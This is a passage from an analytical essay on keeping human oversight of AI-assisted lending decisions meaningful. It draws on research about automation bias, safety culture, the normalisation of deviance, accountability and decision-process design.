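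In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more detected errors. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, observed the units and found that staff in some of them discussed mistakes much more openly than in others. Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. If a lending department reports no bad recommendations from its AI model, the model may therefore be excellent, or staff may be afraid to report its errors.

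### Professional duty and the default answer

Professional duty gives people a standard that does not come from their employer. A doctor who signs a diagnosis she does not believe has breached that duty, even if hospital policy allowed it. The duty does not guarantee that professionals will check AI output, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that AI invented. But it does affect whether professionals feel entitled to disagree with that output.

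Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States who used AI in healthcare, finance or management. The six doctors saw evaluating and overriding the AI as a normal part of their work. "We make the final call," one radiologist said. A recruiting director could also reject the AI's recommendation, but described a workplace in which it "becomes the starting point". Anyone who disagreed with it had to explain themselves to the team, and choosing another candidate felt "like the decision that needs defending".

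The bank's officer is formally allowed to override any refusal, as the doctors are. But if his colleagues expect a reason for every override and never for a confirmation, he will soon work like the recruiter, and an override button or a clause in a statement of responsibilities will do little to change that. This is probably the best argument for culture, although the evidence for it comes from a small number of people describing their own habits, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether the doctors caught more errors.

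The five finance workers in the study had less room for professional judgement. Software approved or denied the loans, and the staff explained the results to customers. One loan officer recalled being unable to tell two friends in very similar situations why only one of them got a loan. Two branch managers thought the software had failed to take into account that some bankruptcies followed natural disasters or problems with medical insurance. They had little means of recording such exceptions or changing the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry: workers still have to answer for outcomes after authority over them has moved to the AI. The international federation of air traffic controllers, IFATCA (2025), has a similar worry and has raised the possibility that employers will one day compel controllers to follow the machine's instructions.

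### Evidence from hospitals

Most measurements come from healthcare without AI. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units of ten US hospitals. The nurses rated how far their unit practised the habits of a high-reliability organisation, such as discussing errors and questioning assumptions. Over the next six months, the units reported an average of 12 medication errors each.

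Units with stronger habits reported fewer errors. In the statistical model, a unit one standard deviation above average would report about 11% fewer, or a little over one fewer in six months. The link was stronger where nurses trusted their manager, and stronger still where most patients were on care pathways, which are standard plans for treating a condition. Among units with strong habits, those that used pathways extensively reported about three fewer errors than those that did not. Care pathways are a form of process design, so the study supports culture mainly when it is combined with good process.

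Fewer reports can also mean that staff are keeping quiet about errors, as in the units Edmondson studied. Vogus and Sutcliffe argue against that interpretation, noting that managers of units with many reported errors also rated their unit's safety lower. But they acknowledge earlier findings that reporting systems capture only 5–15% of medication errors. In their own data, units where nurses had more trust in their manager also reported more errors after controlling for other factors, which fits Edmondson's explanation.

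Studies of attempts to build such a culture have had mixed results. Morales and colleagues found 11 studies from 2016 to 2025. In one, 32 children's hospitals trained staff in high-reliability principles, and serious safety events fell by 32% over three years, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. That study compared the hospitals with their own earlier rates. Another compared 18 US veterans' hospitals that adopted the principles with 121 that had not yet adopted them. Staff at the 18 reported more safety events, but the two groups did not differ significantly in serious ones. Serious events are rare, so the study could have missed a real difference.

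The evidence on psychological safety is no clearer. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, found nine studies that compared it with objective measures, such as recorded errors and infections. Five found a significant relationship, but not always in the expected direction, and the reviewers drew no clear conclusion. In one radiation oncology department they describe, doctors felt safest of all the professions but were less likely than others to use the reporting system. The bank's officers might likewise say in a survey that they feel free to question the model, but never do so.

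### Responsibility without authority

A company can fail to build a culture of checking even when its staff are enthusiastic. Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, warns that responsibility can become too diffuse to be effective when organisations call ethics or culture "everyone's responsibility". Smith works for Catalyst, a non-profit that promotes inclusion at work, and draws on its survey of 2,891 European leaders about how organisations govern inclusive culture. The leaders described accountability that was already spread across levels and departments and reinforced by performance systems. Smith extends the lesson to AI, concluding that organisations should build accountability for it into decision rights, performance evaluation and managers' authority. The head of credit could follow this advice by appraising officers on the quality of their reviews as well as the number of files they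 clear.

This advice is plausible, but a survey about inclusion cannot show that it works for AI-assisted decisions. Separate Catalyst research on leaders in the UK, France and Germany suggests that policy and practice can differ widely. In that research, 61% of organisations reported having a responsible AI policy, but only 21% of leaders said their organisation was adopting AI in ways that minimised the negative impact on employees.

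Technology companies have already tried relying on persuasion. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. Most product teams were friendly, but the ethics staff usually could not require changes before launch. They depended on diplomacy and on personal contacts that frequent reorganisations broke up. One interviewee said nobody was hostile, but teams would reply that they had no time because they had to launch. Another left because he expected to be the one telling teams to stop a launch, without any protection if they objected.

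Many of these staff also lacked secure positions. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study across eight technology companies, found that contractors and volunteers played significant roles because AI ethics teams were new and small.

A defender of culture can fairly reply that these companies did have a strong culture, one built around speed. Staff learned what mattered from launch dates and revenue targets, and one tactful ethics specialist could not outweigh them. The bank would make the same mistake if it appointed a "responsible lending champion" but kept judging officers on how many files they cleared per day.

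### How a culture loses its standards

Staff who once checked carefully can stop without deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* and called it the normalisation of deviance. Her book studies how it led to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

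Normalisation of deviance starts when people depart from a standard, often for a sensible reason. When nothing bad happens, they take this as evidence that the departure was safe, and the next one needs less justification. After enough repetitions, the group treats the new practice as normal. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* gives an example from NASA, where faith in the backup O-ring helped turn a firm "no-go below 53°F" into the much vaguer view that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". This can happen without anyone intending harm. In a definition quoted by Schneier (2016), people inside the organisation grow so used to the practice that they no longer consider it deviant.

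In his first week, the bank officer opens all 60 letters each day. One Friday the queue is long, so he skips the letters from applicants with very low scores, who would probably fail anyway, and nobody complains. By the second month he skips those letters every day, and by the fourth he opens a letter only if the score is close to the cut-off. The applicant who cared for her parent scores well below it, so he would not open her letter. When a new colleague arrives, he teaches her that letters are for borderline cases. The written policy still tells them to read the file, and both believe they are following it.

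The bank receives little evidence to correct them. Suppose three letters a day would have reversed a refusal. Over 20 working days, that makes 60 wrong refusals. If one in 30 of those applicants complains, the bank receives two complaints a month, which look like isolated mistakes. Meanwhile the queue is shorter, and a manager with a cost target may congratulate the officers. Acord (2025) warns in *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*, a US Army safety article, that normalised deviance is often mistaken for efficiency.

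The drift also weakens the remedies of a just culture. Skipping letters is at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching, but the experienced colleague who would do the coaching now has the same habit. An outsider would notice the problem sooner, so any monthly reassessment of refusals should go to a lender from another department.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI more broadly. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares his concern about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. Organisations that relax their precautions and suffer no visible harm may come to consider the risk acceptable.

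### Auditing and enforcing a culture

Critics consider culture too vague to rely on. A regulator can read a policy or inspect a software log, but cannot easily tell whether officers care about applicants' letters, and a bank cannot order its staff to be curious.

Advocates reply that aviation already measures culture and protects parts of it by law. A case study for the UK's research assessment exercise, the REF, describes a statistically tested survey for air traffic organisations. It covers management's commitment to safety, cooperation between staff, and whether people believe it is safe to report incidents. A presentation by the EU's railway agency, ERA (2023), explains that EU Regulation 376/2014 prohibits aviation employers from disadvantaging staff because of their incident reports. Employers can also make binding promises themselves. *Restorative Just Culture* (Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz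 and Dekker, 2024) describes a European airline whose pilots can replay a puzzling flight with colleagues, on the agreed condition that no disciplinary investigation follows. A bank could offer the same terms to officers who raise a puzzling refusal.

This reply is only partly convincing. Staff who fear blame may give safe answers in a survey, so a bank would also need to look at behaviour, such as how often officers open letters, override the model and report problems. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite reviews that found little empirical evidence on just culture in healthcare and concluded that changes were often more symbolic than real.

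Their own cases also include people who spoke up to no effect. A cargo worker told his supervisor six times that a dangerous load lacked proper packing and labels. The load went anyway, and the worker received fifteen fines, which the authorities later withdrew. Air traffic controllers repeatedly reported that their radio system was failing and asked for flights to stop, but managers only reduced the traffic. The bank's officer could be in the same position if he reports that he has 45 seconds for most files. A ban on retaliation would protect him, but it would not oblige the head of credit to give him more time.

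## The case for designing the decision process

The lending software could give the officer that time by limiting how many files it sends him. If it stopped at ninety, the head of credit would have to hire someone or let applications wait, whatever she thought of his complaints.

The main argument for process design is that a step the software requires still happens when people are busy or forgetful. Habits and written duties depend on somebody remembering them, and sometimes on that person being willing to annoy a manager. A microwave oven that will not run with its door open protects even a careless cook. Similarly, software that made the officer open a letter before confirming a refusal would remove the easiest way of ignoring it, though he could still leave it unread.

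### Why requiring a human is not enough

Legislators often respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". All 41 depend on people being able to oversee an algorithm reliably, and Green argues that most research contradicts this.

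An organisation can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who clicks "approve". Even people with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and US judges have frequently overridden algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which are supposed to make oversight meaningful, can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more. Green also cites a more encouraging evaluation, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But a legislator who requires oversight without testing it cannot know which result to expect.

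The requirement can also do harm by reassuring people about a tool they would otherwise have questioned. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computed risk score in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change a sentence, and that the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to change one. The bank's board would make a similar mistake if it tolerated the model's known errors because an officer reviews every refusal.

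Green would require institutions to justify both the algorithm and the planned human checks before using them. A government agency would first explain in writing why the decision suits an algorithm. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances, and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. The agency would also have to show by experiment that people can do the checking it plans to assign them, ideally by testing laypeople in a laboratory first and then the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

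Testing the algorithm alone would not be enough. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating AI in hospitals, notes that two systems with identical technical performance can lead to very different outcomes depending on how clinicians use them.

A bank has no electorate to consult, but its board could demand the same evidence before the launch. Officers could reassess 200 old applications for which experienced lenders had agreed on the right decision, with the model's score visible for half of them. If the officers caught fewer wrong refusals when they could see the score, the board would know that their review was a weaker safeguard than it had assumed.

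Green doubts that better design can fully fix human oversight. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. This objection is weaker at the bank, where the officer can read something that the model cannot.

### Institutionalised distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, builds on Green's proposal and asks how to organise the overseers. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because institutions such as elections and independent courts allow for the possibility that officials will fail them. People who oversee AI may also fail, because they lack the skill to find errors or have reasons not to look.

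Laux proposes six principles for oversight. Organisations should justify their oversight with evidence that it works, and rotate auditors so that none becomes dependent on a client. Groups should take some decisions, in case one member has bad motives. No oversight body should have so much power that nobody can check it. People affected by a decision should be able to challenge it. The public should be able to see how the oversight works and how well it performs.

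These principles can conflict, because rotating an auditor out loses valuable experience. Laux wrote mainly about public institutions and did not test the principles in practice. Distrust is compatible with the open culture that Reason and Edmondson recommend, because a check on every file does not accuse anyone in particular, unlike a manager's decision to recheck one officer's work.

### What each device is for

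The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This targets anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to influence later thinking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how strong anchoring can be. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct so that radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 wrong, so the figures do not predict performance in a hospital. But a radiologist who had already written down a rating would at least have noticed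 that the AI's was different.

Judging first also keeps reviewers in practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people maintain the skill to oversee an AI system by doing the work the AI now does.

The wording of the AI's output also affects decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an earlier experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged features of the case, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without AI. At the bank, the officer would have a reason to look for a letter instead of moving on if the system showed a flag such as "eight months without salary" rather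 than "refuse".

A forced pause is meant to keep officers from rushing. The software might wait 30 seconds before showing the score, in the hope that the officer studies the file in the meantime. This is a crude method, because at 300 files a day the pauses would add up to two and a half hours, and an officer who resents them can look at his phone instead of the file.

Approving and rejecting the AI's output should take equal effort. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* warns that if approval takes one click and rejection needs a written justification, the system encourages approval. Some agencies deliberately make rejection harder by requiring a written reason and a supervisor's consent for each override. Green thinks that practice deserves testing, which makes sense given his evidence that many overrides are harmful. A bank that worries about staff both accepting bad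 outputs and overriding good ones could ask for a one-line reason either way.

Thresholds determine which cases a person reviews, so that reviewers can concentrate on the cases that need attention. A common rule sends a case to review when the model's confidence is low. That rule would have missed the bank's applicant, whose score was well below the cut-off. The letter that made her case unusual could not lower the model's confidence, because the model could not process it. The bank should therefore also send files to review when they contain information the model cannot process, starting with any that have an attachment.

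Limiting the number of cases per reviewer protects the time that the other devices need. Separation of duties means that different people set a rule, apply it and check the result, so nobody reviews their own work. The EU's AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification and generally requires two people to verify a match. Laux thinks two are too few for individual errors to cancel out, and would add a third if accuracy is the aim. A second person can still make it harder for one officer to act on a bad incentive.

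Planted test cases show whether reviewers are still checking the AI's recommendations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment in which clinicians in a simulated ward received some deliberately unsafe AI recommendations, such as a large increase in a drug dose that did not suit the patient. The experiment tested whether they would reject the advice or ask a senior colleague. A bank can do this more cheaply by adding old files with known answers to the queue. Some of these files should have correct scores, because otherwise an officer could pass the test by overriding everything.

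Records make it harder for people to retell events in their own favour. *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an article from the London School of Innovation, proposes a useful test. If an AI-enabled decision caused harm tomorrow, could the organisation explain within days what happened, who owned each part of the process and what evidence they used?

Finally, someone needs the authority to stop the system. Without that authority, a reviewer who discovers a pattern of errors can correct only the cases that reach them. The University of Kent lists smaller powers that reviewers also need, including the power to pause a case, ask for more information or refer the case to a colleague.

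### Experiments on forcing people to think

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick, intuitive judgement and push a person to think before deciding. Doctors have long used some of them, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought them into research on AI advice with the experiment in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the choices of 199 online participants who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrate.

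A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. Another version had no AI.

| Design | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
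| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. People still did much better on those questions without any AI, and the designs did not significantly change accuracy over the whole task. The three designs performed about equally well, so the experiment does not show that having people judge first works better than making them wait 30 seconds.

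Participants tended to catch fewer of the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted more, and they rated the forcing designs as more complex. A bank that chose its software by asking officers which version they preferred could easily choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the forcing designs significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

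More recent tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group had no prompt. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than the "what if" group but not significantly fewer than the control group. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful.

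*Who Does What?* examines the roles people give language models in decisions. It cites studies in which forcing made automation bias worse, and it mentions alert fatigue, in which doctors stop responding to frequent warnings.

A field study offers more encouragement for letting people work before the AI responds. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), software commented on clinicians' work and marked serious concerns in red. The share of visits in which its first comment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the comments, while it stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. Clinicians who saw the comments seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes without prompting. But those who left the most red warnings unresolved got worse towards the end of the study, and the researchers suspected they had disengaged.

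So a prompt that helps people with one task may do little for another, and people's own impressions are a poor guide to what helps them. This strengthens Green's case for testing each arrangement with the staff who will use it.

### The lending process, rebuilt

The bank could combine the devices like this, with illustrative numbers.

1. Before the launch, the head of credit explains in writing why the bank should use the model. The chief risk officer tests the officers on old applications, with and without the score. The board sees the results before it approves anything.
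2. Each morning, the software sorts the 300 applications. All 60 with a letter or other document go to an officer. Of the other 240, the bank automatically approves 140 that score comfortably above the cut-off. The remaining 100, which include a random handful of high scorers, also go to an officer.
3. Two officers share these 160 files. Neither can receive more than 90 a day, so if one is ill, 70 files wait.
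4. The officer sees the file without the score. The software will not accept a decision until he has opened every attachment. He then enters "approve" or "refuse" and a one-line reason.
5. The software shows him the score and any flags. Keeping his answer and changing it take the same number of clicks.
6. If his final answer differs from the model's, a second lender decides the case without seeing either answer. The second lender also receives a random sample of the refusals on which the officer and the model agreed.
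7. Each week, the chief risk officer adds ten old files with known answers to the queue. Five of them have a wrong score.
8. The software records the documents, the model version, the cut-off, both of the officer's answers and the time he spent on the file.
9. Either officer can suspend a type of refusal, such as those that follow a career break. The head of credit must reply in writing before it resumes.

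The application from the woman who cared for her parent would now go to an officer because of her letter, despite her low score. He reads the letter and enters "approve". His decision differs from the model's output, so the file goes to the second lender, who also approves the loan.

An officer under pressure could still defeat much of this by opening each letter for two seconds and entering "refuse". His decision about her would then match the model's, and only the random sample might catch the mistake. The planted files are old applications with letters that qualified the applicant, and they are the best protection because he would soon miss several of them. After a bad result, the bank should first check the officer's workload, in keeping with a just culture. If officers expect punishment, they will put their effort into recognising the planted files.

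### Making oversight a workable job

Someone also has to oversee the AI system every day for years. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading students in computer science or psychology. An AI system had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its work, or about 15 seconds per answer.

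Most participants started regrading everything, and later called this inefficient. Many felt frustrated or bored, and some felt useless. In one group, a participant said that somebody had to be responsible for the grade and "we can't say it is the AI".

The participants then designed their own software on paper. They grouped answers to concentrate on important cases, such as students just below the pass mark. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, because deciding on every test drew them back into grading. Another idea was to separate finding errors from correcting them. Some groups added progress bars or reminders to take a break. Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into twelve points for designers to consider, on matters such as variety, a clear role, feedback, contact with colleagues and a manageable load.

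In the rebuilt lending process, judging first means doing the work again, which the workshop participants found very frustrating. This repetition is easier to justify for the 60 files with documents, where the officer can contribute something the model lacks, than for the other 100. If the bank's tests showed that officers rarely improved on the model in those 100 cases, the bank could check a sample of them and look for patterns instead.

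These ideas came from 12 people, and nobody measured whether the paper designs would help reviewers catch more errors. Some might have the opposite effect. For example, one group wanted a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared, but Faas and colleagues warn that human-like or animal-like characters could make overseers more biased or too reliant on the AI.

### Who sets the thresholds

Critics object that process design only moves responsibility to whoever configures the process. The officer no longer chooses which letters to read. Somebody else has decided that 140 applications a day need no reader and that 90 files are a reasonable day's work, and that person may be an engineer who entered a number during installation. LSI argues that such thresholds are a governance choice, not a technical preference, and warns that an organisation can leave responsibility formally intact while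 nobody exercises it in practice.

Responsibility does move, as the objection says, but advocates of design can reply that the new decision is much easier to examine. When the officer began skipping letters from applicants with very low scores, nobody recorded it. Under the rebuilt process, the head of credit would have to change the routing rule to save the same amount of time, and the software would record her name, the date and her reason.

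Other people could then estimate the harm. If two of the three daily letters that would reverse a refusal come from applicants with very low scores, exempting those applicants from review would cause about 40 wrong refusals in 20 working days. Green welcomes this upward shift in accountability because he thinks the leaders who choose an algorithm should answer for it, rather than the front-line staff who operate it.

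The reply holds only if somebody reads the record and has the power to object. A bank could log every change to its thresholds for years without anyone looking at the log. If the head of credit can set the limit and raise it when the queue grows, the limit protects the officer only as long as the head of credit wants it to. Separation of duties would help, for example by requiring the chief risk officer to approve any change.

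Even a well-kept record cannot determine what the threshold should be. Laux warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about questions of value, such as what makes an algorithm's decisions fair. A test can show how many wrong refusals a faster process would cause, but the board still has to decide how many it will accept.

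## Whether being answerable makes people check AI output more carefully

The case for naming an owner depends on people working more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, sometimes with people receiving automated advice, and found that it holds only under some conditions.

### Judging results and judging methods

The bank's head of credit could judge the loan officer on his results (outcome accountability) by counting the loans he approved that later defaulted. Or she could judge him on how he made his decisions (process accountability) by picking ten of his files each month and asking him what he read and why he decided as he did.

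Judging loan officers by their results takes less work than reviewing how they decided, and a manager would not need to understand each file. But results depend partly on luck, and an officer judged on defaults is safest if he refuses everyone the model refuses.

Process accountability removes that incentive but can reward the appearance of care. If the head of credit checks only whether the officer opened the letter, he can open it without reading it. She also has to know what a good method looks like, since an officer can follow an outdated lending policy perfectly. The reasonable-steps test in the Senior Managers regime is mainly process accountability, although a regulator usually applies it only after something has gone wrong.

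### When accountability improves judgement

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, the standard review of the psychology, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people have to learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. They also have to believe that the audience is well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with the process than with a particular result, and entitled to ask for their reasons.

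When these conditions hold, people tend to anticipate objections and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. When they know what the audience thinks, they often just move towards its view. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right. If nobody asks the officer about a refusal until the applicant complains, he is already committed to it and will tend to justify it. He may also move towards the view of the head of credit, because she approved the model and he can guess which answer she would find easier to accept.

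Whether the extra thinking helps depends on the source of the error. According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability reduces biases that come from paying too little attention. It has no effect when people lack the training to do better, and it can make a bias worse when the biased choice is the easiest to justify. An officer who skips letters is paying too little attention, so accountability could help him. But it could also make him more likely to follow the model, because "the model recommended refusal" is a very easy justification.

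Workplace research supports the warning about conformity. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, accountability could lead managers to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects from earlier research, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

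### Accountability and automation bias

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students did the kind of simulated flight task that Skitka described to NASA, with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They responded to events while using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target.

The experimenters told four groups of students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. One group had to justify its overall performance, another the accuracy of its decisions, a third its response times and a fourth its tracking with the joystick. A fifth group was not accountable for anything.

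Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they answered for overall performance or accuracy, but not when they answered for response times or tracking. This is probably the most useful result for an organisation deciding what to put in a named owner's job description. The officer at the bank already answers for how many files he clears, but in this experiment accountability for speed did not make people check the machine.

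The result did not clearly hold for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar automation failures, and the accountability they imposed had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, and these pilots may have been more careful people to begin with. The experimenters may also have added little to the responsibility that professional pilots already feel. Either explanation gives some support to advocates of organisational discipline.

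Reminding people of their responsibility seems to do little. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which emphasising participants' responsibility for the final decision did not help, but telling them about the system's error rates and biases led them to choose suitable candidates more often. A clause stating that the officer "remains responsible for every decision" is close to the reminder that did not help.

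### Penalties and deadlines

A penalty can put more pressure on people than a reminder. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 24 reviews. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The AI was wrong about half of the chosen reviews.

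Everyone did eight reviews under each of three kinds of pressure. In the baseline condition, a correct answer earned a bonus of $0.50. In the penalty condition, a wrong answer also cost $0.80. In the timed condition, people earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong at first accepted correct advice, and how often people who were right at first rejected wrong advice. They also varied the explanation that came with the advice. One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third read a short explanation by ChatGPT. The table compares each kind of pressure with the baseline bonus within each of these groups.

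| Explanation | Penalty for errors | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected less wrong advice, little change in accepting correct advice | Much the same as with the penalty |
| Highlighted words | Accepted more correct advice, rejected as much wrong advice | Worse at both |
| Written explanation | Worse at both | Significantly worse at both |

The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The time limit had a more consistent effect, but it was harmful. People took about 20 seconds per review when they were limited to 30, and one said they "just went with" the AI's decision in the timed cases.

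The written explanations raised accuracy overall. They also helped people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but only when people were not under extra pressure. ChatGPT had written each explanation to fit the AI's decision, so it could produce a plausible explanation even when the decision was wrong.

The penalty may have failed because the task is hard. People can tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time, and more effort doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to look for. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's view that accountability cannot replace missing skill. The officer is in a better position because the letter contains the answer and he knows how to read it. The participants also had nobody to explain their decisions to, so the experiment tested only the effect of consequences, which is one part of accountability.

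### Being seen to follow the AI

The best recent evidence comes from a real labour market. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred pictures into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". They chose a category, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. A human resources specialist would assess their work, and good assessments improved their chances of a second job at double the pay.

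All the workers knew that the specialist would see their accuracy. Some also knew that the specialist would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at choosing when to switch. Their final accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1% for the others. Always taking the AI's answer would have given an accuracy of about 85%.

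Workers seem to have feared that following the AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement, and they had some reason to. When Almog asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on accuracy. Telling workers that the specialist had been reassured about their track record did not remove the effect. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who were observed used the AI less and performed worse, even when the observer's opinion could not affect their pay.

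A low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping. If the head of credit tracked how often the officer disagreed with the model, the officer could satisfy her by disagreeing more often, without reading any more letters. She would learn more from his results on planted test files.

Almog's experiment deserves more weight than the older laboratory studies because the workers were doing their usual job for an employer they believed in. But it compares two kinds of accountability, and every worker was assessed in some way, so it shows only that the wrong kind of scrutiny can do harm, not that scrutiny in general does. The AI was also an image classifier, and people may treat fluent text from a current language model differently.

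### Why accepting the AI's answer can be rational

Checking takes effort, and a reviewer may decide that it isn't worth it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a formula. Suppose that a reviewer gains γ from a correct decision and loses β from a wrong one, and that working out the answer independently costs λ in effort. The AI is right with probability P_AI and the reviewer with probability P_H. A reviewer who weighs these up will accept the AI's answer whenever

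P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Even a reviewer who knows that the AI is less accurate than they are will accept its answer if the difference in accuracy is small compared with the effort of checking. Larger stakes reduce the relative weight of that effort, which is the formal argument for penalties.

At the bank, suppose the model is right about 90% of applications with letters, and the officer would be right about 95% if he spent five minutes reading each letter. Reading 20 letters would then take him 100 minutes and prevent one wrong decision on average, so he has reason to do it only if he would rather do 100 minutes of work than make a wrong decision. If his only incentive is a penalty, and only one wrong refusal in 30 leads to a complaint, the penalty has to be as unpleasant as 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of extra work. If the bank detected half of all wrong refusals, a penalty equivalent to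 200 minutes would be enough. Detecting more mistakes can therefore encourage checking as much as harsher penalties can, and it is less likely to frighten staff into hiding their mistakes.

Holstein and colleagues tested rewards instead of penalties. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned money only for correct answers. A second group earned less for each correct answer but received a bonus whenever they reached it independently. A third group could earn a larger version of the bonus, but only on images where the AI was unsure.

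On images that people usually classify better than the AI, accuracy was 49.9% without a bonus, 48.2% with the flat bonus and 57.3% with the targeted one. Many people gamed the flat bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. With the targeted bonus, people found the work more demanding and finished fewer images, and overall accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

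The bank could apply the same idea by asking the officer to account in detail for the 60 files with documents, where he can add something, and in less detail for the rest.

### Lawyers as a field test

Lawyers are personally answerable for what they file in court. A judge can fine them, and their professional body can suspend or disbar them. Their citations are also unusually easy to check, because they can look up each case and read it. Even so, courts keep finding filings that cite cases an AI system invented.

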